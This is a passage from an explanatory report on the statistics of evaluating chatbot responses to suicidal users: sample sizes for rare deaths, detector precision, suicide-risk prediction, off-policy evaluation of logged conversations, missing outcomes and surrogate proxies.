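Suppose 200 per 100,000 users who decline outside help die by suicide each year under the current response policy, and 160 would die under a new one. (These rates are also invented.) The company assigns users to the two policies at random. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, known as 80% power, and accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. A standard formula gives the number of users needed in each group:

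n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.002 and p₂ = 0.0016, each group needs about 176,000 users. The company should expect about 350 deaths under the old policy and 280 under the new one. Chance typically shifts the difference between the groups by about 25 deaths, so the test will usually detect a difference of 70.

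If the company learns of only 2% of deaths, it observes rates of 4 and 3.2 per 100,000 and needs about 8.8 million users per group. It would again expect to record about 350 and 280 deaths, because detecting a fall of one fifth takes roughly that many known deaths. Detecting a smaller improvement takes far more users. For a fall of one tenth, the company would need about 744,000 users per group if it knew of every death and 37 million if it knew of 2%.

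A very large service may have enough users but observe too few of the suicides. By the estimate based on OpenAI's figures, more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT, so finding 352,000 for the two groups is feasible. Finding 17.6 million could take months or be impossible, depending on how many of the same people return each week. Better records would help much more than extra users. The Institute of Medicine's *Reducing Suicide* (2002) cites studies suggesting that official statistics miss about 30% of suicides. A company that learned of the other 70% would need only about 252,000 users per group.

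The figure of 8.8 million is also correct only if the company hears of the same share of deaths under both policies. If it heard of 2% under the old policy and 2.5% under the new one, perhaps because relatives are more likely to notice longer conversations, it would record 4 deaths per 100,000 in both groups and could not detect the improvement with any number of users.

Researchers who use death as their main outcome may have to study whole regions. *A regional systems intervention for suicide prevention in the Netherlands (SUPREMOCOL)* describes a trial covering the province of Noord-Brabant. The trial's planners calculated that they would need at least 184 suicides a year to detect a 20% fall, and the province had 365 in 2017.

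### Recognizing a crisis

Rarity also makes it hard to find the conversations in which a user is in crisis, but this is a different problem. If 150 of 100,000 users (0.15%) show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a detector with 95% sensitivity flags about 142 of them. If its specificity is 99%, it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,850 users, or about 1,000 people, so only about one flag in eight is correct.

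*Precision* is the share of flags that are right, and *recall*, or sensitivity, is the share of real cases that a detector finds. This detector has 12.5% precision and 95% recall. A stricter threshold would raise precision but miss more people in crisis. OpenAI faces this tradeoff in its own estimates and compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a test for that disease had the error rates above, fewer than one in 100 of its flags would be right.

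The same arithmetic supports OpenAI's warning that small changes in measurement can shift its estimates. If specificity rose from 99% to 99.1%, the detector would flag about 100 fewer people, a drop equal to two thirds of the number of real cases. A company that counted flags without correcting for errors could mistake this for a large fall in the number of suicidal users.

Many false alarms probably come from people who are distressed but not suicidal. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* first prompted GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, without labeled examples. The model struggled to separate suicidal language from signs of depression or anxiety, so the researchers added eight examples to the prompt. Newer models may well do better without examples.

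Developers can improve a detector because they can check its flags. A clinician or a second model can read the 1,100 or so flagged conversations, and the corrections can become training data. A reader can't check in the same way whether a user will die next month. False alarms also do little harm if they only lead the chatbot to ask whether the user is safe, though they would do far more if each one sent the police to someone's home.

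### Predicting who will die

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years that had tried to predict suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. The studies predicted these outcomes only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy had not improved over the 50 years. However, they rarely tested several risk factors together, while clinicians usually consider many at once.

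Combining risk factors improves predictions of suicide, but not enough to identify the individuals who will die. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 37 studies that used at least two factors to classify psychiatric patients. Over about five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others, but 44% of the suicides were among patients outside the high-risk group. Clinicians' own predictions have also been poor. In another meta-analysis, 70% of the patients who harmed themselves after leaving the hospital had been judged not to be at risk.

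Franklin's group recommended machine learning, and many researchers tried it. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records. For suicide, the algorithms had 45% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In groups where 0.7% of people died by suicide within a year, 6% of those flagged as high risk did. In a general population with a rate of 0.01%, about 1 in 1,000 of those flagged would. Spittal and colleagues found the algorithms no better than older risk scales and judged them too inaccurate for screening patients or deciding who gets treatment.

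Some results in narrower groups look better. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts*, a study of 1,818 emergency department patients, found that a short questionnaire filled in by the patient improved predictions of suicide attempts over the next one and six months, especially when combined with health records. *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks* (2026) reports 65% sensitivity and 86.2% accuracy among patients with post-traumatic stress disorder who had received opioids. However, predicting that nobody in the main group would have a suicide-related outcome would be right 87.3% of the time, because only 12.7% of those patients had one.

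A company would most want to predict suicide over the next few hours or days, when prediction is weakest. For patients recently discharged from psychiatric hospitals, Teismann and colleagues estimate about 77 false alarms for every correct prediction of suicide over a year, and roughly 4,600 over a single day, because so few people die on any given day. Asking the chatbot to judge the risk doesn't avoid the problem. The chatbots in Elbarbary and colleagues' review, all older models, agreed with experts about the highest and lowest risks but could not reliably distinguish the levels between. A newer model that always agreed with clinicians would still have as much difficulty predicting suicide as they do.

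Risk scores can still be useful for groups. In one study that Spittal and colleagues cite, the 5% of mental health patients with the highest scores accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. That is a good reason to offer those patients inexpensive help, or to study them first. But a company can't use the scores in place of outcomes, because a score calculated from what a user wrote before the reply can't measure the reply's effect.

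### Getting more events from fewer people

Studying people at higher risk produces more events per person. *Prevention of suicide* (Gunnell and Frankel, 1994) reports that about 1% of people who deliberately harm themselves die by suicide within a year. At that rate, detecting a one-fifth fall in suicides would take about 35,000 people per group instead of 176,000. High-risk people may also have more to gain from treatment. The Institute of Medicine describes a 1997 review of 13 outpatient trials. Six of the trials excluded high-risk patients, and none of those found a significant benefit, while six of the other seven did.

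The results may not apply to other users. Someone treated in a hospital after self-harm has already met doctors, so hearing a chatbot recommend help again may make little difference. The effect could be much larger, for better or worse, on a user who has told nobody. Gunnell and Frankel point out that no small, easily identified group accounts for a large share of suicides. Testing a policy only on a high-risk group would therefore not show how it affects many of the people who die by suicide.

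Researchers can also follow people for longer. If the invented rates of 200 and 160 per 100,000 held steady for five years, the totals would reach about 1,000 and 800, and 35,000 users per group would again be enough. Real studies usually gain less. In the discharge figures that Teismann and colleagues use, the yearly suicide rate is about 2,950 per 100,000 in the first week but averages 484 over the first year, so each later month adds fewer deaths. People also drop out. When the Institute of Medicine reanalyzed a study of 300 suicidal young adults, so many had left after six months that it could not use the later follow-ups.

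Longer follow-up also changes what is measured. A reply that helps someone survive one night may have little visible effect on whether they are alive five years later, after other crises, treatments and conversations. By then the company will almost certainly have replaced the model that wrote the reply.

Many trials use a *combined outcome*, which counts suicide attempts as well as deaths. France has about 11,400 suicides and nearly 200,000 attempts a year, so counting both gives more than 18 times as many events as counting deaths alone. A trial in the general population can still need to be very large. Gandré, Le Jeannic and colleagues (2020), in *The PRINTEMPS study*, planned to test whether local promotion of a suicide-prevention app would reduce attempts and deaths. They calculated that a simple two-group trial would need 1,229,350 people to detect a fall from 0.215% to 0.190% of inhabitants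 a year.

A combined outcome works much better in a high-risk group. *A randomized controlled multicenter trial of post-suicide attempt case management*, a Japanese study of people who had attempted suicide, expected attempts or deaths to fall from 15% to 10.5% a year and calculated that it needed 518 people per group. *Attempted suicide short intervention program for older adults 65+ (ASSIP-OA)* needed only 60 per group, largely because it assumed that repeat attempts would fall from 30% to 10%. To detect a fall of one fifth, from 30% to 24%, it would have needed about 860 per group. Changing how a chatbot words its replies is unlikely to prevent two thirds of attempts, so a company would probably need a larger trial than ASSIP-OA.

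Attempts far outnumber deaths, so they largely determine the combined total. Suppose a policy cut attempts in France by 10% but raised deaths by half. The total would fall from 211,400 to 197,100, an apparent improvement of 7%, even though 5,700 more people had died. Researchers can report deaths separately, but a trial that needs the combined outcome usually has too few deaths to detect such a rise.

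Adding suicidal thoughts makes events even more common. The Institute of Medicine calculates that detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes 1,826 people per group, while detecting one from 50% to 25% takes 46. But the combined result is then an even weaker guide to deaths. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* describes several meta-analyses in which suicidal thoughts were only weakly associated with later suicide. Among patients with mood disorders, the odds of suicide were 1.49 times as high for those with suicidal thoughts, with a confidence interval of 0.92 to 2.42, which includes no difference. Also, if repeated referrals teach users to stop mentioning suicide, the company will record fewer suicidal thoughts even if nobody feels better.

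## Estimating the effect of a new response from old conversations

A company considering a new response policy already has a log of conversations from the old one. If the old model sometimes repeated a referral after a refusal and sometimes did not, the company can use the log to try to estimate what a different mix would have led to. Researchers call this *off-policy evaluation*. It is attractive for conversations about suicide because no user has to receive an untested reply.

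The method was developed in settings with plentiful feedback. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) gives the example of internet advertising, where a log shows whether a user clicked on the ad they saw but not whether they would have clicked on another. The first examples here assume that the company knows what happened to every user, because the calculation is easiest to follow that way. Later examples drop this assumption.

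### Reweighting the log

Suppose 10,000 users have declined outside help. The old model repeated the referral to 1,000 of them (10%) and continued the conversation without it for the other 9,000. Over the next year, 30 users in the first group (3%) and 360 in the second (4%) attempted suicide. The new model would repeat the referral 90% of the time. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the later versions of the example.)

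Let x be the situation and a the reply. The old policy gives reply a with probability π₀(a | x), and the new policy gives it with probability π(a | x). As before, H is 1 if the user attempts suicide within the year and 0 otherwise, and h(x, a) is the average of H among users in situation x who receive reply a. The company wants to know the attempt rate under the new policy:

R(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | x) h(x, a) ].

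The sum runs over the possible replies, and E averages over the situations users are in. Here R(π) is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 4% = 3.1%, compared with 3.9% under the old policy.

The log has the wrong mix of replies for this purpose. *Importance weighting* corrects the mix by counting each conversation i more or less heavily, according to how much more or less often the new policy would give the logged reply:

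wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ).

A conversation with a repeated referral gets weight 0.9/0.1 = 9, and one without gets 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The estimate is the weighted average over all n conversations,

R̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ Hᵢ,

which gives (9 × 30 + 0.11 × 360)/10,000 = 3.1%, the right answer. It works because reply a turns up in the log with probability π₀(a | x). Multiplying by the weight cancels π₀ and leaves π.

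With two replies and no other information, the company could have combined the 3% and the 4% directly. Weights become useful when the old policy's choice of reply depended on the user. If the old model repeated the referral more often to people who stated an intent to die, the group that received it would contain more attempts whatever the referral's effect. Dividing by the probability of the reply in each situation removes this distortion, provided that x includes everything that influenced both the reply and the outcome. A chatbot company can meet this condition more easily than a hospital, because a model's reply depends only on chance and the text it received, which the company can store.

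Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. The 1,000 conversations with a repeated referral now carry 90% of the total weight, so chance differences among them affect the estimate more. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². It is about 1,230 here, which means the company's 10,000 conversations give roughly the precision of 1,230 equally weighted ones.

A simple refinement deals with one source of noise. The old model might by chance have repeated the referral to 1,060 users instead of 1,000. At the same attempt rates, the formula would then give 3.3%, because the weights add up to about 10,530 instead of 10,000. The *self-normalized* estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

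R̂ = Σᵢ wᵢ Hᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

This brings the result back to 3.1%. It introduces a slight bias, which shrinks as the log grows.

### Predicting outcomes instead

The *direct method* uses no weights. The company fits a statistical model ĥ(x, a) that predicts the attempt rate for any situation and reply, and averages its predictions over the replies the new policy would give:

R̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) ĥ(xᵢ, a).

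The estimate varies little by chance, but it is only as accurate as the predictions. Dudík and colleagues point out that ĥ is fitted without considering the new policy, so its predictions may be most accurate for replies that the new policy would seldom give. In the example, 90% of the training data come from conversations without a repeated referral. If ĥ is right about those but predicts 3.5% after a repeated referral, where the true figure is 3%, the estimate is 3.55%.

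The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the predictions and uses weighted data to correct them:

R̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) ĥ(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ (Hᵢ − ĥ(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ].

The last term is the weighted gap between what happened and what the model predicted. Among the 1,000 users who heard the referral again, the model predicted 35 attempts and there were 30. Each of the five excess predicted attempts has a weight of 9, so the term lowers the estimate by 45 in 10,000, from 3.55% to 3.1%.

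The name refers to a guarantee that Dudík and colleagues prove for this use. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the reply probabilities are right. When both are wrong, the two errors multiply. Suppose the old model repeated the referral 10% of the time, but the company believes it was 11.1%, perhaps because the log mixes several versions. The estimates are then as follows, where the true value is 3.10%.

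| Estimator | Old probabilities correct | Old probability overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 3.10% | 2.84% |
| Self-normalized | 3.10% | 3.11% |
| Direct method, with the faulty prediction | 3.55% | 3.55% |
| Doubly robust, with the faulty prediction | 3.10% | 3.15% |

The self-normalized estimate does well because the same mistake applies to every conversation and nearly cancels out. It would not cancel if the company misjudged the probabilities more in some situations than in others. On nine standard datasets where the researchers knew the true answer, the direct method was badly biased, while the doubly robust estimator was unbiased and less noisy than importance weighting.

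### Replies the old model never gave

All of these estimators require *overlap*, which means that the old policy must have given every reply that the new one might give. Suppose the old model had never repeated a referral, and 4% of all 10,000 users attempted suicide. Every logged conversation would get weight 0.1, and importance weighting would estimate the attempt rate under the new policy at 0.4%, a tenfold improvement. The estimate is so low only because the log has no data on the reply that nine users in ten would receive under the new policy. The self-normalized version gives 4%, the old policy's rate, and the direct method's estimate depends on how the prediction model extrapolates to a reply that was not in its training data.

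This matters in practice for the choice between repeating a referral and stopping. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 almost never repeated a referral and Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always did, so a log from Claude would contain very little information about Gemini's behavior. Before calculating anything, a company can check for this problem by counting how often the old model gave the reply in question to users in each kind of situation.

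### Long replies and long conversations

The weight of 9 treats "repeats the referral" as a single reply. But a language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The weight is therefore the product of the ratios of the new model's probability to the old model's for each token. If that ratio is 1.05 for every token in a logged reply of 200 tokens, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or nearly 17,300. If the ratio is 0.95, the weight is about 0.00004. One conversation can thus outweigh thousands of others even when the two models differ by only 5% on each token.

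Developers meet the same problem in training, when they update a model on replies that an earlier version wrote. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) notes that the product grows exponentially with length and makes the updates very noisy. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, show that the exact correction at each token multiplies the ratios for all the tokens up to that point, and they observe unstable training when the two versions differ a lot. Both papers replace the exact weights with approximations. Developers can check such an approximation by testing the trained model on mathematics problems, as Lei and colleagues did, but they have no comparable way to check an estimate of suicide attempts.

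One remedy is to cap the weights, for example at 50, which reduces the noise but pulls the estimate toward the old policy. Another is to group replies by content, so that every repeated referral counts as the same reply and the weight is 9 again. This assumes that the new model's referrals would work as well as the old model's. But wording may matter, as Laura Reiley's complaint about bullet points suggests. We may not be able to tell from the old log how well differently worded referrals work.

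Weights also multiply from one turn to the next. Suppose a user declines help five times, and each time the new model would repeat the referral with probability 0.9 and the old model with probability 0.1. A conversation with all five repetitions gets weight 9⁵, or 59,049, but the old model produces all five in only one of every 100,000 such conversations. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured the ratios for AI agents on four multi-step tasks, such as shopping on a simulated website, and found that the ratios spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

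The company could avoid this by evaluating one turn at a time, but it would then be testing the new reply in situations that the old replies created. A user who has heard the same recommendation four times may be irritated or persuaded, or may have left. The user's state at the fifth refusal depends on the policy, and a log from a model that rarely insists contains few users who have been pressed repeatedly.

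Replies also depend on what the user has just written, which makes it easy to mistake an effect of a good conversation for its cause. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) studies this problem at Crisis Text Line, a US service where volunteer counselors text with people in distress. Counselors write "you're welcome" after a texter thanks them, so the phrase will be common in conversations that went well, but telling counselors to use it more would achieve nothing. Similarly, a counselor may sound more positive with a texter who is easier to help.

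Zhang and colleagues compared counselors who worked the same shifts, because the service assigns conversations at random within a shift. They measured each counselor's habits in one set of conversations and the results in another, so that one friendly texter could not produce both the habit and the good result. Simpler comparisons often overstated how much a habit mattered. Their method estimates the effect of assigning a counselor with certain habits. A company could use it to compare versions of a model, but not to isolate the effect of one reply.

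Even there, the outcomes came from the conversation itself. Texters rated only 29% of conversations in a survey, and 87% of those ratings were positive. The other measure was whether the conversation reached a proper close, as 72% did, or the texter fell silent. Zhang and colleagues warn that those who fill in the survey may be a biased sample and that a texter may fall silent because of a low phone battery.

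### Correcting for outcomes nobody recorded

A company that knows only some outcomes can extend the weighting idea. Let Oᵢ be 1 if it recorded the outcome of conversation i and 0 if it did not, and let eᵢ be the chance of recording that outcome. The estimate becomes

R̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ (Oᵢ / eᵢ) wᵢ Hᵢ.

A recorded outcome that had a one in five chance of being recorded represents five such outcomes. Suppose the company learns the outcome for 20% of users who attempt suicide and 50% of those who do not. It will record 6 of the 30 attempts after a repeated referral and 72 of the 360 other attempts. Each of the 6 counts 9/0.2 = 45 times and each of the 72 counts about 0.56 times, which brings the estimate back to 3.1%. If the company used only users whose outcomes it learned and did not correct for the different recording rates, the self-normalized estimate would be 1.3%.

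*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that skipping the correction for missing outcomes is harmless when they are missing at random but can bias the estimate when they are not. In the paper's simulations, the uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 90% of runs with 500 people but only 82% with 1,000, because the intervals had narrowed around the wrong number. The corrected intervals contained it in 93 to 98% of runs.

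The difficulty is finding eᵢ. The 20% and 50% in the example are assumptions, and the log is not enough to calculate them because it omits the number of unrecorded attempts. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that finding eᵢ is impossible without extra information, even if both the outcomes and the chance of recording them follow simple known formulas.

The extra information can come from a *shadow variable*, which is related to the outcome but does not itself affect whether the outcome is recorded. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) uses the patient's next recorded state. A patient who feels worse may skip a quality-of-life questionnaire, but the hospital still has the next blood test.

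An invented example shows the logic. Among patients who did return the questionnaire, 80% of those who were doing badly and 20% of those who were doing well had an abnormal test afterwards. Among patients who skipped it, 50% had an abnormal test. If the same relationship holds for them, the share p who were doing badly must satisfy 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.5, so p is one half. Wei and colleagues generalize this with a *bridge function* b, which turns the situation s, the treatment a and the next state s′ into a substitute for the missing outcome R. They choose b so that it is right on average for every possible value of the outcome:

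E[ b(s, a, s′) | R, s, a ] = R.

One approach is to estimate b from patients with recorded outcomes and apply it to the other patients. This avoids modeling the probability that an outcome is recorded.

Both corrections fail when the outcome is death. Wei and colleagues assume that every possible outcome has some chance of being recorded. If 10 of the company's users die and it hears of none of them, that chance is zero, so the formula divides by zero, and there is no recorded death to count more heavily. If the company hears of 2% of deaths, as in the earlier example, one known death after a repeated referral would count 9/0.02 = 450 times. A single letter from a lawyer could then change the result substantially, and the company would still need another source for the 2% figure.

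The next state doesn't help either, because a user who has died sends no further message. The company could treat silence as the next state and reason as with the blood test, but it would need to know how often users fall silent after recovering and how often after dying. It can't check the second rate without recorded deaths. Silence also can't serve as a shadow variable, because it is the reason the outcome is missing.

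Wang and colleagues' application to real patients illustrates the gap. They evaluated treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using intensive-care records covering up to 48 hours after its onset. About 72% of patients had incomplete records because they left intensive care early or died. The researchers corrected for early discharge but set the deaths aside, since few patients died in that time. Setting deaths aside is defensible in a study of how organ function responds to fluids over two days, but it would remove the most important cases for a company that wants to know whether a reply prevents suicide.

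### When users choose the model

The old policy and the user often both influence which replies the user receives. The user may choose an app, pick a model from a menu or write custom instructions. Sophie Rottenberg, for example, used a prompt instructing ChatGPT not to refer her elsewhere. Someone who seeks out a chatbot that won't mention crisis lines may differ from other users in ways that the log doesn't record, such as having had a bad experience in a hospital. If a larger share of that chatbot's users attempt suicide, the cause could be the chatbot or the kind of person who prefers it.

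Crisis Text Line largely avoids this problem because it assigns texters to counselors at random, as *Adapting from Downturns* (2026) explains in a study of more than 1.5 million of its conversations. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study what a company can do when users have chosen their own models. They combine three sources: a large log, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a replay system that runs each candidate model on stored contexts to see what it would have written.

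Let X be the context, A the model, M the text it writes, Y the outcome and U whatever is true of the user but absent from the log. From the experiment, the company estimates a scoring rule

r*(x, m) = E[ Y | X = x, M = m ],

the average outcome when a user in context x receives text m. It then replays model a on context x many times and averages the scores of the texts it produces:

q(x, a) = E[ r*(x, M) ], with M drawn from the replays of model a.

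Jin and Syrgkanis prove that q(x, a) is the average outcome that model a would cause in context x. The experiment and the replays are enough to identify it. The log is not needed for this, however large it is, and serves only to make the estimate less noisy afterwards. The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The experiment assigns models at random, so hidden traits of users have no influence on which model they get.
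- Replay produces the same texts, with the same probabilities, as the live model would, and the experiment covers the kinds of text that appear in the replays.
- The log, the experiment and real use all measure the same outcome, and it depends on the context, the text and the user in the same way in each.
- Once the context and the model are fixed, the user's hidden state has no effect on the text, and the model affects the outcome only through that text.
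- The users in the experiment have the same mix of contexts as the users the company cares about.

The fourth assumption holds when a user asks for a summary and gets one. Jin and Syrgkanis restrict it to a single round and state that it generally fails in longer interactions. In a crisis conversation, a user's despair shapes their second message, which in turn shapes the model's next reply, so the hidden state affects the text and the assumption fails. Replay fails for the same reason. The company can rerun a new model on the user's opening message, but the user wrote the stored second message in response to the old model's reply, and nobody knows what they would have written in response to the new one.

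The theorem would still apply if a company treated the whole conversation up to the refusal as the context and changed only the next reply, with the same model handling everything afterwards for all users. The company could then estimate the effect of making one more recommendation, but not the effect of a policy that keeps making it.

How small the experiment can be depends on how often the outcome is observed. One of the paper's tests involved choosing among 20 models for summarizing news articles, with an AI judge scoring the summaries. With 20 randomized scores and a log of 2,000, the best method that used the log lost 0.0128 points compared with always choosing the best model, while using the experiment alone lost 0.0170. With 200 randomized scores, the experiment alone lost 0.0121, slightly less than any method that used the log. Two hundred scores were enough because every summary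 gets one. Suicides are rare, so detecting a one-fifth fall would take about 176,000 users per group at the rates used earlier. Whether to randomize such users at all is a separate question.

### Estimates for an AI health coach

At least one study has tried off-policy evaluation on health conversations between real people and a language model. For *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) built a web-based coach that analyzed data from users' wearable devices. Seven students used it over several days and rated 280 of its 350 replies from one to five stars.

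The researchers avoided the problem of token probabilities by reducing each reply to two decisions: which tool the coach used, if any (web search, running code or email), and whether it answered briefly or in detail. They estimated the old policy's probabilities for these decisions from the log and capped the weights at 50, a limit that at most 0.29% of them reached. For tool success and a small engagement score, they used the self-normalized estimator. For satisfaction, they used a doubly robust one that also divides by the estimated chance that the user rated the reply:

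V̂ = (1/T) Σₜ [ q̂(xₜ, π) + (mₜ / p̂ₜ) wₜ (rₜ − q̂(xₜ, aₜ)) ].

Here T is the number of replies, q̂ is the predicted rating, rₜ is the actual rating, mₜ is 1 if the user gave a rating, and p̂ₜ is the estimated probability that they did. This is the correction for missing outcomes described above, with the simplifying assumption that recorded features explain who gives ratings.

The policy of having the coach always use a tool had the highest combined score, 0.304 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 for never using one. But users with low health literacy and high self-efficacy (confidence in their ability to cope) did worse when the coach always used a tool. Their score for tool success and engagement was 0.315 lower than with no tools, and their satisfaction was 1.436 lower on a standardized scale. Choosing the policy with the best average score would have made the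 coach worse for these users.

The results are fragile. Seven people fell into four groups, so at least one group had a single member. The ranking of policies also depended on how the researchers combined the scores. Always using a tool scored slightly lower than never using one on average satisfaction, and lower on the unweighted score for tool success and engagement. It scored higher only on the combined score, which weights the parts differently for users with high and low literacy. Ozolcer and Bae call their findings early and do not claim to estimate a policy's long-run value, since they evaluate each turn separately.

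The danger they illustrate is still real in crisis conversations. Repeating a referral might help most users but drive away the few who have told nobody else. To estimate the effect on those few, the company needs enough of them in the log, with enough recorded outcomes, and it may not know which users they are.

### Newer methods for language models

Several recent methods reduce the problem of exploding weights by checking whether the old model wrote something similar, rather than exactly the same words. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao, et al., 2025) chooses among prompts for a model that writes personalized movie descriptions. Its weight compares how often the old and new policies produce sentences close in meaning to the logged one, a much easier condition for the old policy to meet than an exact match. The paper assumes the outcome is a click or similar feedback,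 which is available for every user and easy to collect.

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, drop token probabilities altogether, which is useful because outsiders often cannot see them. Their method turns each prompt and response into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then weights the old model's responses so that they match the new model's as closely as possible, using *optimal transport*, a technique that finds the cheapest way of moving one distribution onto another. The final estimate has a familiar shape:

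V̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ ĝ(zⱼ) + Σᵢ wᵢ (gᵢ − ĝ(zᵢ)).

The first sum averages an AI judge's scores ĝ over N responses from the new model. The second corrects the judge's errors using old responses with human scores gᵢ. The estimator was tested on a public dataset of human votes between chatbots, where it estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to those of rival models. With a panel of small models as the judge, its average error was 4.9 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for the doubly robust estimator and 41.4 for importance weighting. On a second benchmark, its advantage was smaller and the results varied much more from run to run.

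The method assumes that the judge makes similar mistakes on texts with similar meanings. This is plausible for general preferences but less so for replies to a suicidal person. Liu and colleagues warn that two texts that differ only in a negation can be close together in embedding space but have very different consequences. "I'll stay with you until you call" and "I'll stay with you, so you don't need to call" share most of their words. The outcome Xiang and colleagues study is a human preference between two answers, and they leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

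Liu and colleagues evaluate a new agent over several turns with a *world model*, which learns from logged episodes how an environment responds to actions. The agent acts, the world model generates what happens next, and the two alternate until the task ends. The estimate is the average predicted reward over many such runs. Across six test configurations, the resulting rankings of policies had an average correlation of 0.82 with the true rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best older estimator averaged 0.48, and several older estimators often ranked policies in the wrong order.

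Most of the policies in each test were copies of one agent with different shares of random actions mixed in, which are easier to rank than two sensible ways of talking to someone in crisis. The tests measured whether the ranking was right, but a company would also need to know how large the difference between policies is. Each logged episode ended in a reward, such as for a correct answer or a suitable purchase, so the world model could learn from these outcomes. A world model of suicidal users could learn from a company's log what people tend to write next, but not which of them later died, because the log contains no examples of deaths.

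Simulating the messages may be hard. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) describes a model that learned which questions to ask patients by training on 1,600 real conversations with pharmacists, with another 400 used for testing. Its developers had no faithful simulator of the patients, so they scored the model on proxy measures, with targets that a language model had extracted from the later part of each conversation. A chatbot company could similarly estimate how a new policy would affect something its log does record, such as whether users later write that they have called someone.

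## Proxy outcomes and when they mislead

A *proxy outcome* is something measured early that stands in for the outcome that matters, such as a message in which a user mentions having called someone. A chatbot company has to rely on proxies because its models can learn only from what it records. But a response policy can improve a proxy and still lead to more suicide attempts, and the company may see only the improvement.

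A conversation about suicide offers several candidates:

| Proxy outcome | What it may indicate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| User approval, such as a thumbs-up | The user liked the reply | What the user did next, and the views of everyone who gave no rating |
| Return visits | The user is alive and willing to write | Whether the user is recovering or relies on the chatbot instead of other people |
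| Silence | The user has stopped writing | The reason, which could be recovery, another app, a hospital stay or death |
| Clicks on a helpline link | Interest in help at that moment | Whether the user called, and whether those who didn't click found help elsewhere |
| Calls to a helpline | The user tried to reach a person | Whether the call helped, and what happened to those who didn't call |
| Scores for suicidal thoughts | How the user has been feeling | Users who don't answer, or don't answer honestly |

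It isn't clear whether return visits and silence are good or bad signs. A user who has found a therapist may never open the app again, while one who is getting worse may open it every night. Calls and scores for suicidal thoughts are closer to the outcome but harder to obtain, because calls take place on someone else's phone line and scores require the user to fill in a questionnaire. The meta-analyses described earlier also found that suicidal thoughts are only weakly associated with later suicide. Rubric scores are proxies too, but they rate the reply and contain no information about what the user did.

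### When a proxy can replace the outcome

Statisticians call a proxy that stands in for the true outcome in a study a *surrogate*. In 1989, Prentice set a strict standard for surrogates, which *Informed decision‐making*, a paper on how to evaluate them, quotes. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The main condition, now known as *Prentice's criterion*, is that once the surrogate is known, the treatment provides no further information about the outcome:

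P(H = 1 | S, a, x) = P(H = 1 | S, x).

As before, H is 1 if the user attempts suicide within the year, a is the reply and x is the situation. S is the surrogate. For example, cancer trials often use tumor size as a surrogate for survival. If a drug shrinks tumors but damages the heart, a patient who took it has worse prospects than a patient with an equally small tumor who didn't, so the criterion fails.

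Few single measurements meet this standard. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several. The method uses two datasets. One is an experiment that records the treatment and the proxies but not the outcome. The other records the proxies and the outcome but not the treatment. From the second dataset, a researcher estimates the risk for each combination of proxies and background:

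m(s, x) = P(H = 1 | S = s, X = x).

This predicted risk is the *surrogate index*. The researcher calculates it for everyone in the experiment and compares the averages of the two treatment groups. The difference equals the effect on the true outcome if the experiment assigned treatments at random and two further assumptions hold. The first, *surrogacy*, is Prentice's criterion applied to all the proxies together. The second, *comparability*, is that people with the same proxy values and background face the same risk in both datasets.

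Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training program in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three other sites. Their estimate, based on six quarters of records on employment, earnings and welfare, came close to the program's measured effect on employment over nine years. Its standard errors were 35% smaller than those of an estimate based on the full results.

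They could check the prediction because they had the nine years of records. They point out that surrogacy has no testable implications when only the two incomplete datasets are available, so the data would look the same if the assumption were false. A chatbot company usually lacks even the second dataset, because it has clicks and return visits but no outcomes to match with them.

### More calls and more attempts

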